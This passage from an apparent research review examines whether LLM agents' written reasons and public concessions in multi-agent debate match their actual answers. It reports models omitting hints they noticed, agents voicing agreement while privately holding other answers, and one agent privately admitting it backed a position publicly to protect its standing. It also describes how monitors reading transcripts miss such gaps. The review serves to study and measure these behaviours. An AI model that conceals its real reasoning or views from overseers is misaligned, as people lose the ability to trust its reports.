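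The main experiment gives a better idea of hidden influence. In 3,819 trials, the prompt did not ask models to report hints. In 382 of these (10%), the model chose the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint. The true rate of hidden influence is lower, because in some of those 382 trials the model would have made the same mistake without the hint.

Models mentioned the hint in only 20.7% of trials under the ordinary prompt, yet when asked afterwards, they said 99.4% of the time that they had noticed it. Mehta calls this deliberate omission, but a model whose answer did not depend on the hint has no need to mention it. The later admissions are also unreliable, because asking about a hint suggests there was one. In a separate test, models told to look for hints reported them in 68.2% of questions that had none.

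In another test, telling models to report hints raised the share that mentioned the hint from 51.4% to 86.4%, but it also raised the share that followed the hint from 29.5% to 53.2%. The instruction may have drawn their attention to the hint, though Mehta did not match the questions across conditions.

### When the software writes the reasons

Some after-the-fact rationales come from the experiment, not the agent. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) studies groups of Llama-3.1-8B agents that decide whether to escalate or dismiss security alerts. Each agent writes its decision and a one-sentence reason, which its partner can see in some runs.

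The controlling program, or harness, chooses the decision by making its own random draw from the probabilities the model assigned to the two options, rather than using the decision the agent wrote. An agent might therefore write that it is dismissing an alert because the alert is a duplicate, while the harness records that it escalated. When this happens, the harness discards the written reason and, if a partner will see a reason, has the model write a new one for the recorded decision.

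In the runs with visible reasons, the recorded decision contradicted the original reason in 27.2% of 92,874 decisions. The partner received a replacement reason in 11.0% of all decisions and no reason in 16.2%. About one in eight of the reasons partners read therefore justified a decision made by the harness. Magistrali and Shani call these replacements post hoc justifications and warn against treating a generated rationale as evidence of internal reasoning.

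The prompt required agents to write their answer before their reasons. Because a model generates text in order, even the original reasons could not have helped produce the answer. Anyone testing agents for faithfulness needs to check the harness and the response format before attributing a failure to the model.

### Evidence that reasoning changes the answer

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, found that reasoning often protects a model from outside influence. They gave six models questions with a wrong answer suggested by the user or by a Stanford professor, and had them either answer directly or reason first. The table shows how often models abandoned a correct answer for the professor's:

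| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84% | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 | 77% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 18% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50% | 23% |
| o3-mini | 22% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16% | 25% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, and it also followed the user's suggestion more often when it reasoned first. For the other five models, reasoning must have affected the answers, because with the same suggestion in the prompt they departed from it far less often when they had to answer directly. This matches the group experiments by Soffer and colleagues, in which reasoning halved conformity.

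Feng and colleagues also tracked the three open-weight models' preferences at ten intervals during reasoning, using Tuned Lens, a tool that translates a model's internal state into the words it currently favours. The models already showed a preference for the suggested answer before writing their first word, though the instruction to reason had weakened it. As the reasoning continued, some models that began with this preference moved away from it, while others started with their own answer and drifted towards the suggestion.

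The researchers conclude that yielding develops during reasoning and is not fixed beforehand. However, they grouped the cases by final answer, so the preference in each group was bound to end up near that answer. The starting preference is more informative. It often differed from the final answer, which could not happen if the outcome were always settled at the start.

The written text often showed little sign of these shifts. When models recovered from an initial preference for the suggestion, their reasoning usually did not mention the suggestion. When they adopted the suggestion on factual questions, their reasoning most often supported another answer, or none, and then abruptly ended with the suggested one. A careful reader could spot this. On questions of opinion, models more often gave only the arguments for the suggested side, which is harder to notice. Length, vocabulary, sentence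 structure and tone barely changed.

### Swapping the reasons

The most direct way to test whether reasons produce an action is to replace them. Mouseli and Moayedi (*Computation, Not Memory*, 2026) did this with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B in a small file-management task. The agent has to archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one. Occasionally it receives a message that a file's lock has been switched, but not whether the lock is now on or off, so it has to work this out from the history.

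Reasoning made a large difference. Without it, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule about locks, and with it about 2% did. A separate test on saved histories, with a higher rate of violations to begin with, varied what the reasoning contained:

| Text supplied before Qwen3-8B's command | Attempts that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Filler of the same length | 47% |
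| Reasoning written for another episode | 82% |
| An accurate table of every lock | 32% |
| The model's own reasoning | 6% |

Extra text alone did not help, so the content of the reasoning mattered. Even an accurate table was much less useful than the model's own reasoning, perhaps because the reasoning also connects the facts to what the agent should do next.

Mouseli and Moayedi then made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start, and swapped the reasoning between them. With its own reasoning, neither model moved the locked file. With reasoning written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved it in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. In those cases, the models followed the supplied reasoning even though the correct information was still in the prompt.

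The result was less consistent when the lock had been switched since the start. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs with the swapped reasoning and in 4 with its own. The swap made little difference for Qwen3.5-9B, which moved the file in 12 of 303 pairs with the swapped reasoning and in 7 with its own.

Changing only the sentences that stated whether the file was locked altered the action in just one pair. The models seem to have followed the plan at the end of the reasoning rather than the fact that was supposed to justify it. Similarly, if a marking agent writes that a figure has no source and then that it will give a 3, the second statement may determine the mark regardless of the first, so a reader could be wrong to treat the missing source as the reason for the mark.

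Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, found a similar dependence in models that reason about images, including GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. After a model had answered a question correctly, a user asserted a wrong answer. When the model gave in, the researchers replaced its new reasoning with the reasoning it had written before the user's claim and had it answer again. On a set of visual maths problems, this restored the correct answer in 79.2% of cases.

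Both experiments establish that reasoning supplied to a model can control its answer, but not that reasoning controlled the answer in the original run. The restored reasoning on the maths problems had already led to the right answer once, so a model that simply continues from it will usually give that answer again, whatever made it give up that answer the first time.

### Can task, size or method explain the disagreement?

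Much of the apparent conflict comes from the methods. Forcing an early answer tests whether the answer is predictable before the reasoning is written, while swapping the reasoning tests whether different reasoning would have changed the answer. The same response can pass both tests. The first marker might be ready to give a 3 as soon as it has read its peers, and might still give a 4 if the experimenter handed it a paragraph ending "so the mark stays at 4". In that case, different reasoning could change the mark, but the paragraph the marker would normally write only confirms it. None of these studies ran both tests on the same debate responses, which would show how common this is.

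The effect of written reasoning probably also depends on the task. In the file-management task, the agent has to combine several events, and it does this badly unless it writes out the steps. In a debate, the peers' messages already contain an answer and an argument for it, so the agent has less to work out. The results of Batra and colleagues fit this explanation. On Qwen, every change on simple factual questions was predictable before the agent wrote anything, as were 75 to 78% of changes on moral trade-offs and ethical frameworks. The overall figure was 65.4%. The forced-answer test also left out questions with numerical answers, where writing out the steps is likely to matter most.

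Model size explains less. In the debates, Qwen3.5-9B often settled on its answer before writing, but in the file-management task the same model followed swapped reasoning in many cases, at least when no lock had been switched. Reasoning also reduced violations in the file-management task at every size of Qwen3 that Mouseli and Moayedi tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

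This evidence does not settle whether a frontier model decides to change its position while reading its peers' messages or while writing its reply. The three models in the debate experiments have 8 to 10 billion parameters, and Batra and colleagues do not claim that their figures apply to larger or closed models. The image experiments include newer commercial models, but they test pressure from a user, as do Feng and colleagues' experiments.

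## When an agent concedes, has its answer changed or only its words?

Suppose the first marker writes "Good point" and lowers its mark to 3. The teacher then asks it privately what mark the essay deserves. If it replies 4, the concession changed only the mark it gave the group. If it replies 3, its answer has changed too, though not necessarily for a good reason.

Social psychologists distinguish public compliance, which is going along with a group in words, from private acceptance, which is coming to share its view. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) cites studies of people by Deutsch and Gerard (1955) and Kelman (1958) for this distinction. If some members of a group only comply, a count of votes overstates how much the group agrees.

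An agent has only what the model learned in training and the text that the program supplies for each call, so it doesn't keep a private opinion as a person does after leaving a meeting. Researchers therefore need a proxy for one. They can ask the agent for an answer that its peers will not see, read the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers, or examine its activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text.

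### Strong agreement, same answer

Qian measures the same debates in five ways, which he calls layers:

- **Layer A:** how far the agent says it agrees with the message it is answering, on four levels from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".
- **Layer B:** how far the text of its reply agrees, according to a model judge that does not see the agent's label.
- **Layer C:** whether the agent's choice or main conclusion changes after a turn.
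- **Layer D:** how much the probabilities behind its position change.
- **Layer E:** whether its last choice differs from its first.

The debates cover 50 survey questions on political and social issues. None has a correct answer, so neither changing an answer nor refusing to change it is an error. Two or three agents take part, and before each turn the program gives the speaker a friendly, neutral or hostile instruction. The friendly instruction is to seek common ground and concede readily. The hostile one is to attack every position, including the agent's own, and not to agree just to be agreeable.

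These are the results for debates between two agents:

| Models the pairs came from | Strong agreement, friendly | Strong agreement, neutral | Strong agreement, hostile | Turns with a new choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.3% | 87.3% | 16.7% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol | 81.0% | 69.7% | 19.3% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling | 70.7% | 66.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% |

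With three-agent debates included, strong agreement ranged from 70.7% to 96.3% under friendly instructions and from 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones. The labels mostly matched the text, since the judge chose the same label for 82 to 92% of replies. But the agents' first and last choices were the same in 92.2 to 96.6% of comparisons.

Stronger opposition made little difference to how often agents changed their choice. In 300 cases, Qian secretly instructed one agent to argue against the message it had just received. The share of recipients that strongly agreed with their peer fell from 50.0% to 6.3%, but the share that changed their choice was 7.7%, close to the 6.4% in the original debates. He suggests that agents with the same prompt and similar knowledge seldom have anything new to tell one another, and that giving them different information might do more than making them disagree.

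It would be wrong to conclude that the agents' concessions were empty, because most of their strong agreement was not a concession. They were usually agreeing with a peer that had just agreed with them. By the published counts, only about 5% of strongly agreeing turns came with a new choice. When the peer had pushed back and the agent then strongly agreed with it, the picture reverses:

| Models the pairs came from | Strongly agreed with pushback | Share of these with a new choice | Share with a new choice when the agent kept disagreeing |
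|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra | 16 turns | 100% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol | 19 turns | 100% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling | 20 turns | 55% | 1.8% |

These few turns account for more than half of the switches in the two groups of GPT-5.6 models and about a third of those in the mixed group. A full concession to criticism was therefore a good sign that the agent's choice had changed, at least among the GPT-5.6 models.

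However, the prompt may have strengthened this link. The agent writes its reply, label and choice in that order in a single response, and the prompt requires the choice to be consistent with the reply. An agent that conceded only out of politeness would still have to pick the matching option, so the choice is not an independent check on what the agent told its peers.

In one published example of a concession, agents are asked whether homosexuality is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. GPT-5.6 Terra first chooses "not a moral issue" because an orientation harms nobody. Inkling objects that people ordinarily understand the question as asking whether to condemn gay people and their relationships, so this answer could sound evasive. Terra replies that it finds the objection persuasive and switches to "morally acceptable", but adds that it still thinks an orientation,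 considered strictly as a trait, needs no moral approval. Terra changes its choice mainly because it now reads the question differently.

### The probabilities behind a choice

Qian could read answer probabilities only for the two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Before each turn, Qian sent the model the same discussion in a separate request, with reasoning switched off, and asked for the letter of one option. After pushback, the probability of the option the agent already held rose by 3.0 points for Qwen and fell by 1.3 points for Inkling.

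This stability may have little to do with conviction. When the model had seen only the question, the option it went on to choose had an average probability of 45.9% for Qwen and 77.7% for Inkling. Once the prompt contained the agent's own answer and its peer's, those averages rose to 93.0% and 98.7%. Qian attributes the rise to the agent simply having stated an answer, and excludes these first turns from his results.

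A second test gives the agent the paragraph in which it explained its position and asks how far it still agrees, from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). The agent rates the paragraph once after its peer's real message and once after a neutral sentence repeated to about the same length. If *p*(*k*) is the probability of rating *k*, the expected rating is

*μ* = 1·*p*(1) + 2·*p*(2) + … + 7·*p*(7),

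and the effect of the peer's argument is *μ* after the argument minus *μ* after the filler.

When the peer pushed back and the agent kept disagreeing, Qwen's expected rating was 5.81 after the argument and 6.74 after the filler. Its most likely rating dropped from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases of pushback, but in only 1 of 87 cases where the peer strongly agreed. Inkling's rating barely changed. An argument can therefore weaken an agent's support for its own reasons without changing its choice, and a count of reversals does not measure this.

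The probabilities did not predict concessions well. In the 11 comparisons where one of the two models was about to strongly agree with pushback, its old option still had an average probability above 90%. The forced-answer test, by contrast, predicted many of the changes in debate. But there were only 11 cases, and not all of them ended with the agent changing its choice.

### A premise that survives the concession

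An agent's activations might reveal dissent that the agent does not express. Ni and Zou first looked in the activations for the letter of the agent's multiple-choice answer, at the point where the agent stated it. Among agents that had yielded to a majority, the readout ranked their original letter first only about 6% of the time. This could have been mistaken for evidence that the majority had persuaded nearly all of these agents.

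The researchers tested the readout by having a coordinator tell agents which letter to report, whatever their own answer was. In all 1,000 cases, the researchers knew that the agent's own letter differed from the reported one, but the readout never ranked the agent's own letter first. Because it missed these known discrepancies, the 6% figure is uninformative.

Ni and Zou then searched the agent's activations for a premise instead of the answer. In their example, an agent has to name the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia. To answer Madrid, it needs the premise that the country is Spain, and nobody in the conversation mentions Spain. Three scripted peers then all answer Rome. If the agent switches to Rome, the researchers check whether its activations still represent Spain. In practice, agents hardly ever gave in on capital cities, and most of the cases concern people's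 birthplaces and universities.

To read the activations, they use a tool called the Jacobian lens, which converts the numbers at a given layer of the model into a ranking of all the word fragments it could produce. The score is

how often the original premise ranks in the top 100 − how often an unrelated premise does,

averaged over several layers. A score of 0 means that the original premise ranks there no more often than the unrelated one. The rankings contain at least 128,000 fragments.

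They tested four open-weight models, using only facts that each model knew. In half of the conditions below, the program replaced the agent's first answer with a note that it had submitted one:

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Premise score | Gave in, first answer hidden | Premise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
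| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

Agents of all four models still represented the original premise while stating the majority's answer when their first answer was hidden, but the Llama agents barely represented it when that answer was visible. The size of the effect depends on how many of the top fragments are counted. With only the top 10 counted, the scores with the first answer visible were 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and zero for the other models.

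A premise can be present in the activations without being a belief. A model may compute Spain just by reading the phrase "the country that contains the Sagrada Familia", which is still in the prompt. The results with the first answer hidden support this, because the agents could not have copied the premise from that answer. Ni and Zou make the same point and use "dissent" only for a premise that the model represents.

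To test whether the model could still use the premise, the researchers also strengthened it in the activations of agents that had given in, and checked whether the original answer became the most likely one again. At the best setting, it did in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened an unrelated premise. Strengthening the original premise had almost no effect on Gemma and none on Llama. The two Qwen models therefore come closest to public compliance, though the researchers chose the best setting after seeing the results, and the evidence for the larger model is thin.

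A low score is even harder to interpret. When a coordinator ordered agents to state a wrong premise, the original premise scored 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and at most 0.04 for the other models, although nobody had persuaded the agents of anything. An agent that knows what it has to say may not need to work out its own answer, so a low score does not show that it has changed its mind.

Reading the models' activations did not improve group decisions either. In free debates between copies of each model, Ni and Zou compared a vote on the stated answers with a vote on the candidate answers that ranked highest in the activations. After the first exchange, the vote on stated answers was at least as accurate for every model.

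### False answers that agents rarely voice

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, found a gap in the opposite direction. Ten agents, all on the same model, chat about a factual question for 16 rounds. One or three of them are attackers that keep asserting the same false answer. After every round, each of the other agents also answers the question in a separate call that its peers do not see.

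On average across six models and three sets of questions, 0.6% of ordinary agents ended with the false answer when there was no attacker, 44.8% when there was one, and 60.5% when there were three. With three attackers, agents privately gave the false answer after 51.6% of the turns that followed an attacker's message, but publicly endorsed it in 19.7% of those turns.

In one example, the question is where the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born. The correct answer is Amsterdam, but three attackers insist on Orchies. An agent called Grace, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, privately answers Orchies both before and after the second round. In the chat during that round, she remarks on how many of the others have come across Amsterdam and asks about the discrepancy. Anyone reading the chat would think she was undecided.

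Agents that privately held the false answer also hedged or ignored it in most of their turns. They ignored it in 36.6%, hedged in 21.2%, endorsed it in 34.3% and rejected it in 7.4%. In 87.7% of the turns with a false private answer, the agent had already given that answer before the round. Some of the other agents may have adopted it only after speaking, because the private question came at the end of the round. But the share of turns that hedged or ignored the false answer stayed above half even when no message came between the public turn and the private question.

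The format may partly explain the low rate of endorsement. In an open-ended chat, an agent doesn't have to state an answer, and it has less reason to repeat a claim three others are already making than to dispute one it thinks is wrong. Huang and colleagues note that agents with the true answer rejected the false one in 61.9% of their turns, so many agents did state a view. They also acknowledge that their judge may miss implicit endorsements.

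An agent's words can also change before its answer does. Among agents that held the true answer and spoke first in a round, 27.8% of those that endorsed the false answer gave it privately after the round, compared with 1.8% of those that corrected it. Endorsing the false answer may have made agents more likely to adopt it, or the agents that endorsed it may already have been more likely to switch.

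### How private is a private answer?

Random variation cannot explain these results. A private answer is another sample from the model, and models change many answers with no peer involved, but the agents almost never gave the false answer without an attacker. The wording of the private question is a bigger concern. Agents had to answer from their own knowledge "and what was discussed", so an agent could have been summarising the chat.

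Huang and colleagues asked the same agents new questions at the same points in the saved conversations. When they asked which answer the agent itself believed, 86.4% of the false answers stayed false, and the share of agents ending with the false answer fell from 58.8% to 53.1%. The share fell from 69.8% to 54.8% for Gemma-4, but only from 74.0% to 71.2% for GPT-OSS-120B. Removing the labels that showed agents which messages were their own made no real difference.

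The result is still weaker than private acceptance in a person, because it seems to depend on the chat staying in the prompt. The private prompt contained the last five rounds of chat, with up to 15 messages from the attackers. Before the chat began, only 0.2% of answers were false. The attackers did not change the model itself, so an agent that received the question without the chat would presumably give the true answer again.

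An agent's resistance to its peers can also depend on whether it can read its own earlier answer. Hiding their first answer from Qwen3.5-4B agents raised the share that yielded from 8% to 89%. Much of their apparent independence had come from being able to read that answer.

In other experiments, agents conformed in public while disagreeing in private, but the experimenters had assigned them their private views. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) gave agents private beliefs that opposed a group norm and told them to balance honesty with social awareness. In six of the eight models, agents conformed more than 80% of the time on average. With GPT-OSS-120B, most of the dissenting agents hid their assigned view in all 100 scenarios.

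GPT-OSS-120B was also the model most likely to adopt the false answer in the chats about facts. The same model can therefore appear to comply without accepting when the experimenter gives it a view to conceal, and to accept without saying so when the experimenter repeats a falsehood to it, so neither pattern is a fixed trait of the model.

*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) includes private statements in which agents explain their public positions. In one scenario, an environmental charity is deciding whether to endorse a climate measure, and an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro says privately that it "only backed the Chair publicly to protect our standing" and keep access to funding. This statement may continue the story rather than reveal why the agent backed the Chair, because the scenario gives the agent a role and a motive for hiding its view. Private explanations therefore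 need the same tests of faithfulness as public ones.

### Misjudging what peers think

An agent may also yield because it wrongly assumes that its peers privately favour an answer. In what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, people privately reject a norm but follow it because they think everyone else supports it. *Phantom Consensus* tests for something similar in 480 workplace decisions, such as whether a bank should approve an unusual transfer. Four agents first decide separately whether to proceed, block the case or refer it for review. Each then reads ambiguous comments attributed to its peers, decides again and estimates what the others privately decided.

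In the bank case, the right decision is to refer the transfer for review. One comment notes that the client supplied all the required documents, and another that the explanation for the transfer is vague but uses a common term. No comment includes a decision, but together they lean towards approval. A control condition uses neutral remarks about weighing the facts carefully. These are the results for five of the nine models:

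| Model | Right decision alone | With neutral comments | With ambiguous comments | Wrong about peers' private decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 77.6% | 75.2% | 61.2% | 77.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 78.7% | 74.9% | 66.0% | 66.6% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80.1% | 81.1% | 57.9% | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.8% | 57.2% | 59.8% | 73.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 77.0% | 72.8% | 29.2% | 55.6% |

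For most models, the ambiguous comments lowered accuracy far more than the neutral ones did. Llama was an exception. Neutral comments lowered its accuracy just as much, so any extra text may have confused it.

The high error rates in the last column are weak evidence of how well agents understand one another. The researchers, rather than the peers, wrote the comments and designed them to suggest a wrong decision. They then compared the agents' estimates with decisions the peers had made before any comments existed. Because the researchers instructed agents to base their estimates only on the comments, an agent that interpreted them sensibly would often be wrong. In a real discussion, peers' remarks would have at least some connection with their views.

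The misjudgements also may not have caused the bad decisions. Qwen-2.5-7B misjudged its peers least often but lost the most accuracy, while Gemini-3.5-Flash misjudged them most often and lost much less. The comments contained arguments about the case, which could have persuaded an agent regardless of what it thought its peers had decided. *Phantom Consensus* acknowledges that its overall rates cannot show that mistaken beliefs caused the shifts.

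Some agents were right alone but wrong after the comments. When they could see what their peers had privately decided, between 62.3% (Llama) and all (Mistral-Small) of them returned to the right decision. This fits the idea that they had misjudged the group, but most of the private decisions were right, so an agent that merely copied the majority would have recovered too.

### Reading a concession in the transcript

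Suppose the marking system records a private mark after every message. The first marker has publicly moved to a 3, but its private mark is still 4. A teacher who reads only the transcript sees three markers in agreement and misses a disagreement that could justify a second look at the essay. In another run, the marker says nothing about the rainfall figure and keeps its public mark at 4 for now, but privately gives a 3. The teacher would assume the other markers had not influenced it.

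The chats about facts suggest that an agent's public endorsement of a false answer is better evidence of its private answer than the absence of an endorsement is. Combining the averages that Huang and colleagues published for three attackers gives rough estimates. When agents publicly endorsed the false answer, their private answer was also false about nine times in ten, compared with about four times in ten when they did not endorse it. By the same estimates, a monitor that counted only endorsements would miss about two-thirds of the turns in which an agent had adopted the false answer.

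In Qian's debates, a reader can't tell much from "I agree" without checking what the agent is agreeing with. Strong agreement with an ally almost never came with a new choice, while strong agreement with a critic usually did. A reader can check this from the transcript alone.

For the rest, somebody has to collect private answers during the conversation, as both Huang and colleagues and *Phantom Consensus* recommend. Asking more than once would show how much the private answer varies by chance, and asking again with the peers' messages removed from the prompt would show whether it depends on those messages. If the first marker gives a 3 with the other comments in view and a 4 without them, the teacher knows the comments made the difference.

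## Do agents that agree share the same reasons?

Agents whose private answers match their public ones may still hold those answers for incompatible reasons. In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) describe three agents that all recommend atropine for a patient whose slow heartbeat is causing symptoms. Atropine is the right drug, but the agents disagree about how it works. One writes that it stimulates the heart's beta-1 receptors, another that it blocks M2 receptors, and the third that it inhibits the enzyme that breaks down acetylcholine. The second explanation is correct, because acetylcholine slows the heart by acting on M2 receptors. Inhibiting the enzyme would leave more acetylcholine and slow the heart further.

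The example is a diagram, not a transcript, but it shows that a vote leaves out the agents' reasons. A doctor who sees three votes for atropine might take them as three confirmations, although at least two of the agents are wrong about how the drug works. Those agents may have learned in training only that atropine goes with a slow heartbeat. That association gives the right answer here, but it won't help with a patient for whom the mechanism matters, such as one who already takes a drug that acts on the same receptors.

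Agreement is also weaker evidence when agents copy each other's reasons. If three people mark an essay and two of them drop their own reasons to repeat the first marker's, all three marks rest on one reading. The extra marks add no evidence and can hide a mistake. Similarly, in Batra and colleagues' debates, communication made unanimous wrong answers more common.

### Scoring how well reasons match

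Wang and Yang's measure, Cross-Agent Reasoning Alignment (CARA), compares only agents that gave the majority's answer. A program splits each response into steps, usually at numbered points or sentences, and compares every step of one agent with every step of another. If a classifier estimates the probability of a contradiction at above 0.7, the pair scores −1. Otherwise the score measures how similar the two steps are in meaning, with 1 for identical steps.

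Each step keeps only its best score against the other agent's steps. The score for agents A and B is then

½ × (average best score of A's steps + average best score of B's steps).

The program adds 1 and halves the result to give a scale from 0 to 1, then averages over all pairs of agreeing agents.

Suppose agent A writes that the slow heartbeat is causing symptoms (A1) and that atropine works by blocking M2 receptors (A2). Agent B writes that the slow heartbeat needs treatment (B1) and that atropine works by stimulating beta-1 receptors (B2). With invented scores, the comparison might look like this:

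| | B1: needs treatment | B2: stimulates beta-1 |
|---|---|---|
| A1: causing symptoms | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| A2: blocks M2 | 0.40 | −1 |

The best scores for A's steps are 0.90 and 0.40, which average 0.65. For B's steps they are 0.90 and 0.50, which average 0.70. The pair therefore scores 0.675, or 0.84 on the final scale.

The agents contradict each other about how atropine works, but the −1 doesn't enter the calculation because each contradicting step has a better match among the other agent's steps. The published formula counts a contradiction only if a step contradicts everything the other agent wrote. The disagreement still lowers the score, which would have been 0.96 if B2 had matched A2 at 0.95. Wang and Yang also report a contradiction rate, the share of best matches that score −1, but it would be zero for these two agents.

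### Fewer contradictions, but less similar reasons

Wang and Yang applied the measure to debates among three agents, all running on Qwen 2.5 72B. The questions came from MedQA, a set of four-option medical licensing questions, and MedThink-Bench, which covers ten medical fields and offers up to ten options per question.

| Questions | Stage | Contradiction rate | Similarity | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
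| MedThink-Bench | Before debate | 0.144 | 0.801 | 0.896 |
| MedThink-Bench | After debate | 0.054 | 0.769 | 0.881 |
| MedQA | Before debate | 0.104 | 0.801 | 0.895 |
| MedQA | After debate | 0.035 | 0.787 | 0.892 |

The agents contradict one another less, but their reasons also have less in common, a combination Wang and Yang call the consistency illusion. They suggest that agents respond to disagreement by deleting the disputed steps without adopting shared ones. The alignment score barely changed on MedQA, but on 100 MedThink-Bench questions with Llama 3.3 70B it fell by 0.038, more than twice as much as with Qwen.

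After debate, the agents' reasons also matched those of experts less closely. MedThink-Bench includes reasoning steps that clinicians wrote for each question. Agents that voted without debate covered 88.8% of these steps, while agents that had debated covered 80.2%. Accuracy was 41.5% in both cases.

A simpler explanation is that agents wrote less in the second round. The first prompt told them to think step by step. The second asked for an answer in a set format and did not repeat that instruction, though it was still in the conversation. After debate, the program could not extract any steps from some responses, which made the comparison with experts impossible for 35 of the 499 MedThink-Bench questions. This never happened before debate. Shorter responses would contain fewer contradictions, fewer matching steps and fewer of the experts' points, even if the agents' reasons had not drifted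 apart.

Missing responses also make the fall in contradictions uncertain. Wang and Yang could not score about 15% of MedQA questions and 14% of MedThink-Bench questions after debate, which they attribute to debates that ended without a majority. In the worst case, where every best match on those questions was a contradiction, the MedThink-Bench rate rose to 0.188, above the 0.161 for agents that voted without debate. The MedQA rate also rose above its level without debate. When they instead assumed that the missing questions resembled those in the vote without debate, the MedThink-Bench rate was still only 0.069. The alignment score remained lower after debate under both assumptions.

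It is also doubtful that all these debates lacked a majority. The reported MedQA accuracy after debate was 84.2%, so if questions without a majority counted as wrong, the vote must have been right on 421 of the other 424, which is hard to believe. Either the accuracy figure counts the missing questions differently, or many of them had a majority answer and lacked only the written steps.

### Does the score measure shared reasons?

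Three people with medical training rated how well the reasons matched in 50 pairs of responses, on a scale from 1 to 5. Some pairs came from ordinary debates and others from a stricter format, the Grounded Debate Protocol. The raters agreed closely with one another, but their ratings had a correlation of only 0.26 with the alignment score. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.14 with the contradiction rate, which should have been negative because more contradictions should mean a lower rating. With 50 pairs, this positive correlation may well be due to chance.

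Part of the problem is that all 50 pairs had fairly high scores, which leaves little variation to correlate. Even agents that had chosen different answers scored between 0.83 and 0.95. Medical responses to the same question share much of their vocabulary whatever they conclude, so the score partly measures whether two texts cover the same subject. Jeripity Venkata's similarity scores for opposite answers had the same weakness.

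The human ratings also suggest that reasons as incompatible as those in the atropine example are uncommon. Even the third of pairs with the lowest alignment scores had an average rating of 4.00, which the instructions define as "substantially aligned". Wang and Yang classified the 50 lowest-scoring correct answers from ordinary debate on each set of questions. Contradictory premises accounted for only one case on MedThink-Bench and two on MedQA, although the formula would hide some such cases. Agents that adopted the majority answer without writing any reasoning steps accounted for 15 cases on MedThink-Bench and 11 on MedQA.

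These experiments therefore give stronger evidence that debate reduces the reasoning that agents write down than that it makes their reasons incompatible. Both models date from 2024 and the debates had only one round, so the results could differ with newer models or longer discussions.

### Overruled minorities in medical teams

An answer can also reach a majority without anyone resolving the objections to it. *MedAgentAudit* (Gu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,600 cases from six systems in which agents play medical specialists or debate a diagnosis. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, with Qwen3-VL for questions that included images. Another DeepSeek model audited each discussion and recorded how opinions changed.

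A correct minority gave in to a wrong majority in 24% to 38% of cases, depending on the system, and won the majority over in at most 2.3%.

The larger figure is almost certainly too high. Each of the audit's four categories requires a majority and a minority, yet for five of the six systems the categories add up to 100%, even though all the agents were right from the start in 68.6% of the successful cases, which left no minority. On MedXpertQA, an expert-level test on which no system got more than 27% right, the audit put 75% to 82% of cases from five systems in the category for overruled correct minorities. That category seems to include most wrong final answers, whether or not any agent had given the right one.

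Two people also coded the failures by hand. Of the failures they identified, 5.9% were suppression of a correct minority and 19.7% were agreement on an error that came from a gap in the model's knowledge.

By this count, the main danger in these teams is that no agent has the right answer, because all of them run on the same model and share its mistakes. Giving the agents different roles, such as cardiologist and radiologist, did not reliably help, since agents that make the same general remarks offer only one opinion. In one system, the auditor found no role-specific insight in any case, and in another it found some in 43% of cases.

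Longer discussion had mixed effects. The auditing model listed the important contradictions between agents and inserted them into later prompts. The share of these contradictions still unaddressed at the end of a round fell from 66.1% in the first round to 31.0% in the third. But over the same period, the share of decisions that followed the majority instead of the best-supported argument rose from 20.7% to 35.1%. Both measures depend on the auditing model's judgement of which contradictions matter and which argument is best.

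### Facts that only one agent has

Agents can also share the same reasons and still be wrong, if none of them mentions the facts that would change their minds. Social psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which everyone knows the facts that favour a wrong option and each person also holds a piece of the evidence against it. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) built 65 such tasks for language models in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*.

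In one of them, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. All of them know that West City has hotels ready, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each also knows one other fact:

- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
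- A massive fire has blocked the truck.

Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving only the driveway to North Hill. But nobody tells the agents that their information differs. If they discuss only what they all know, they can agree on East Town for the same reasons, and they would get a high alignment score.

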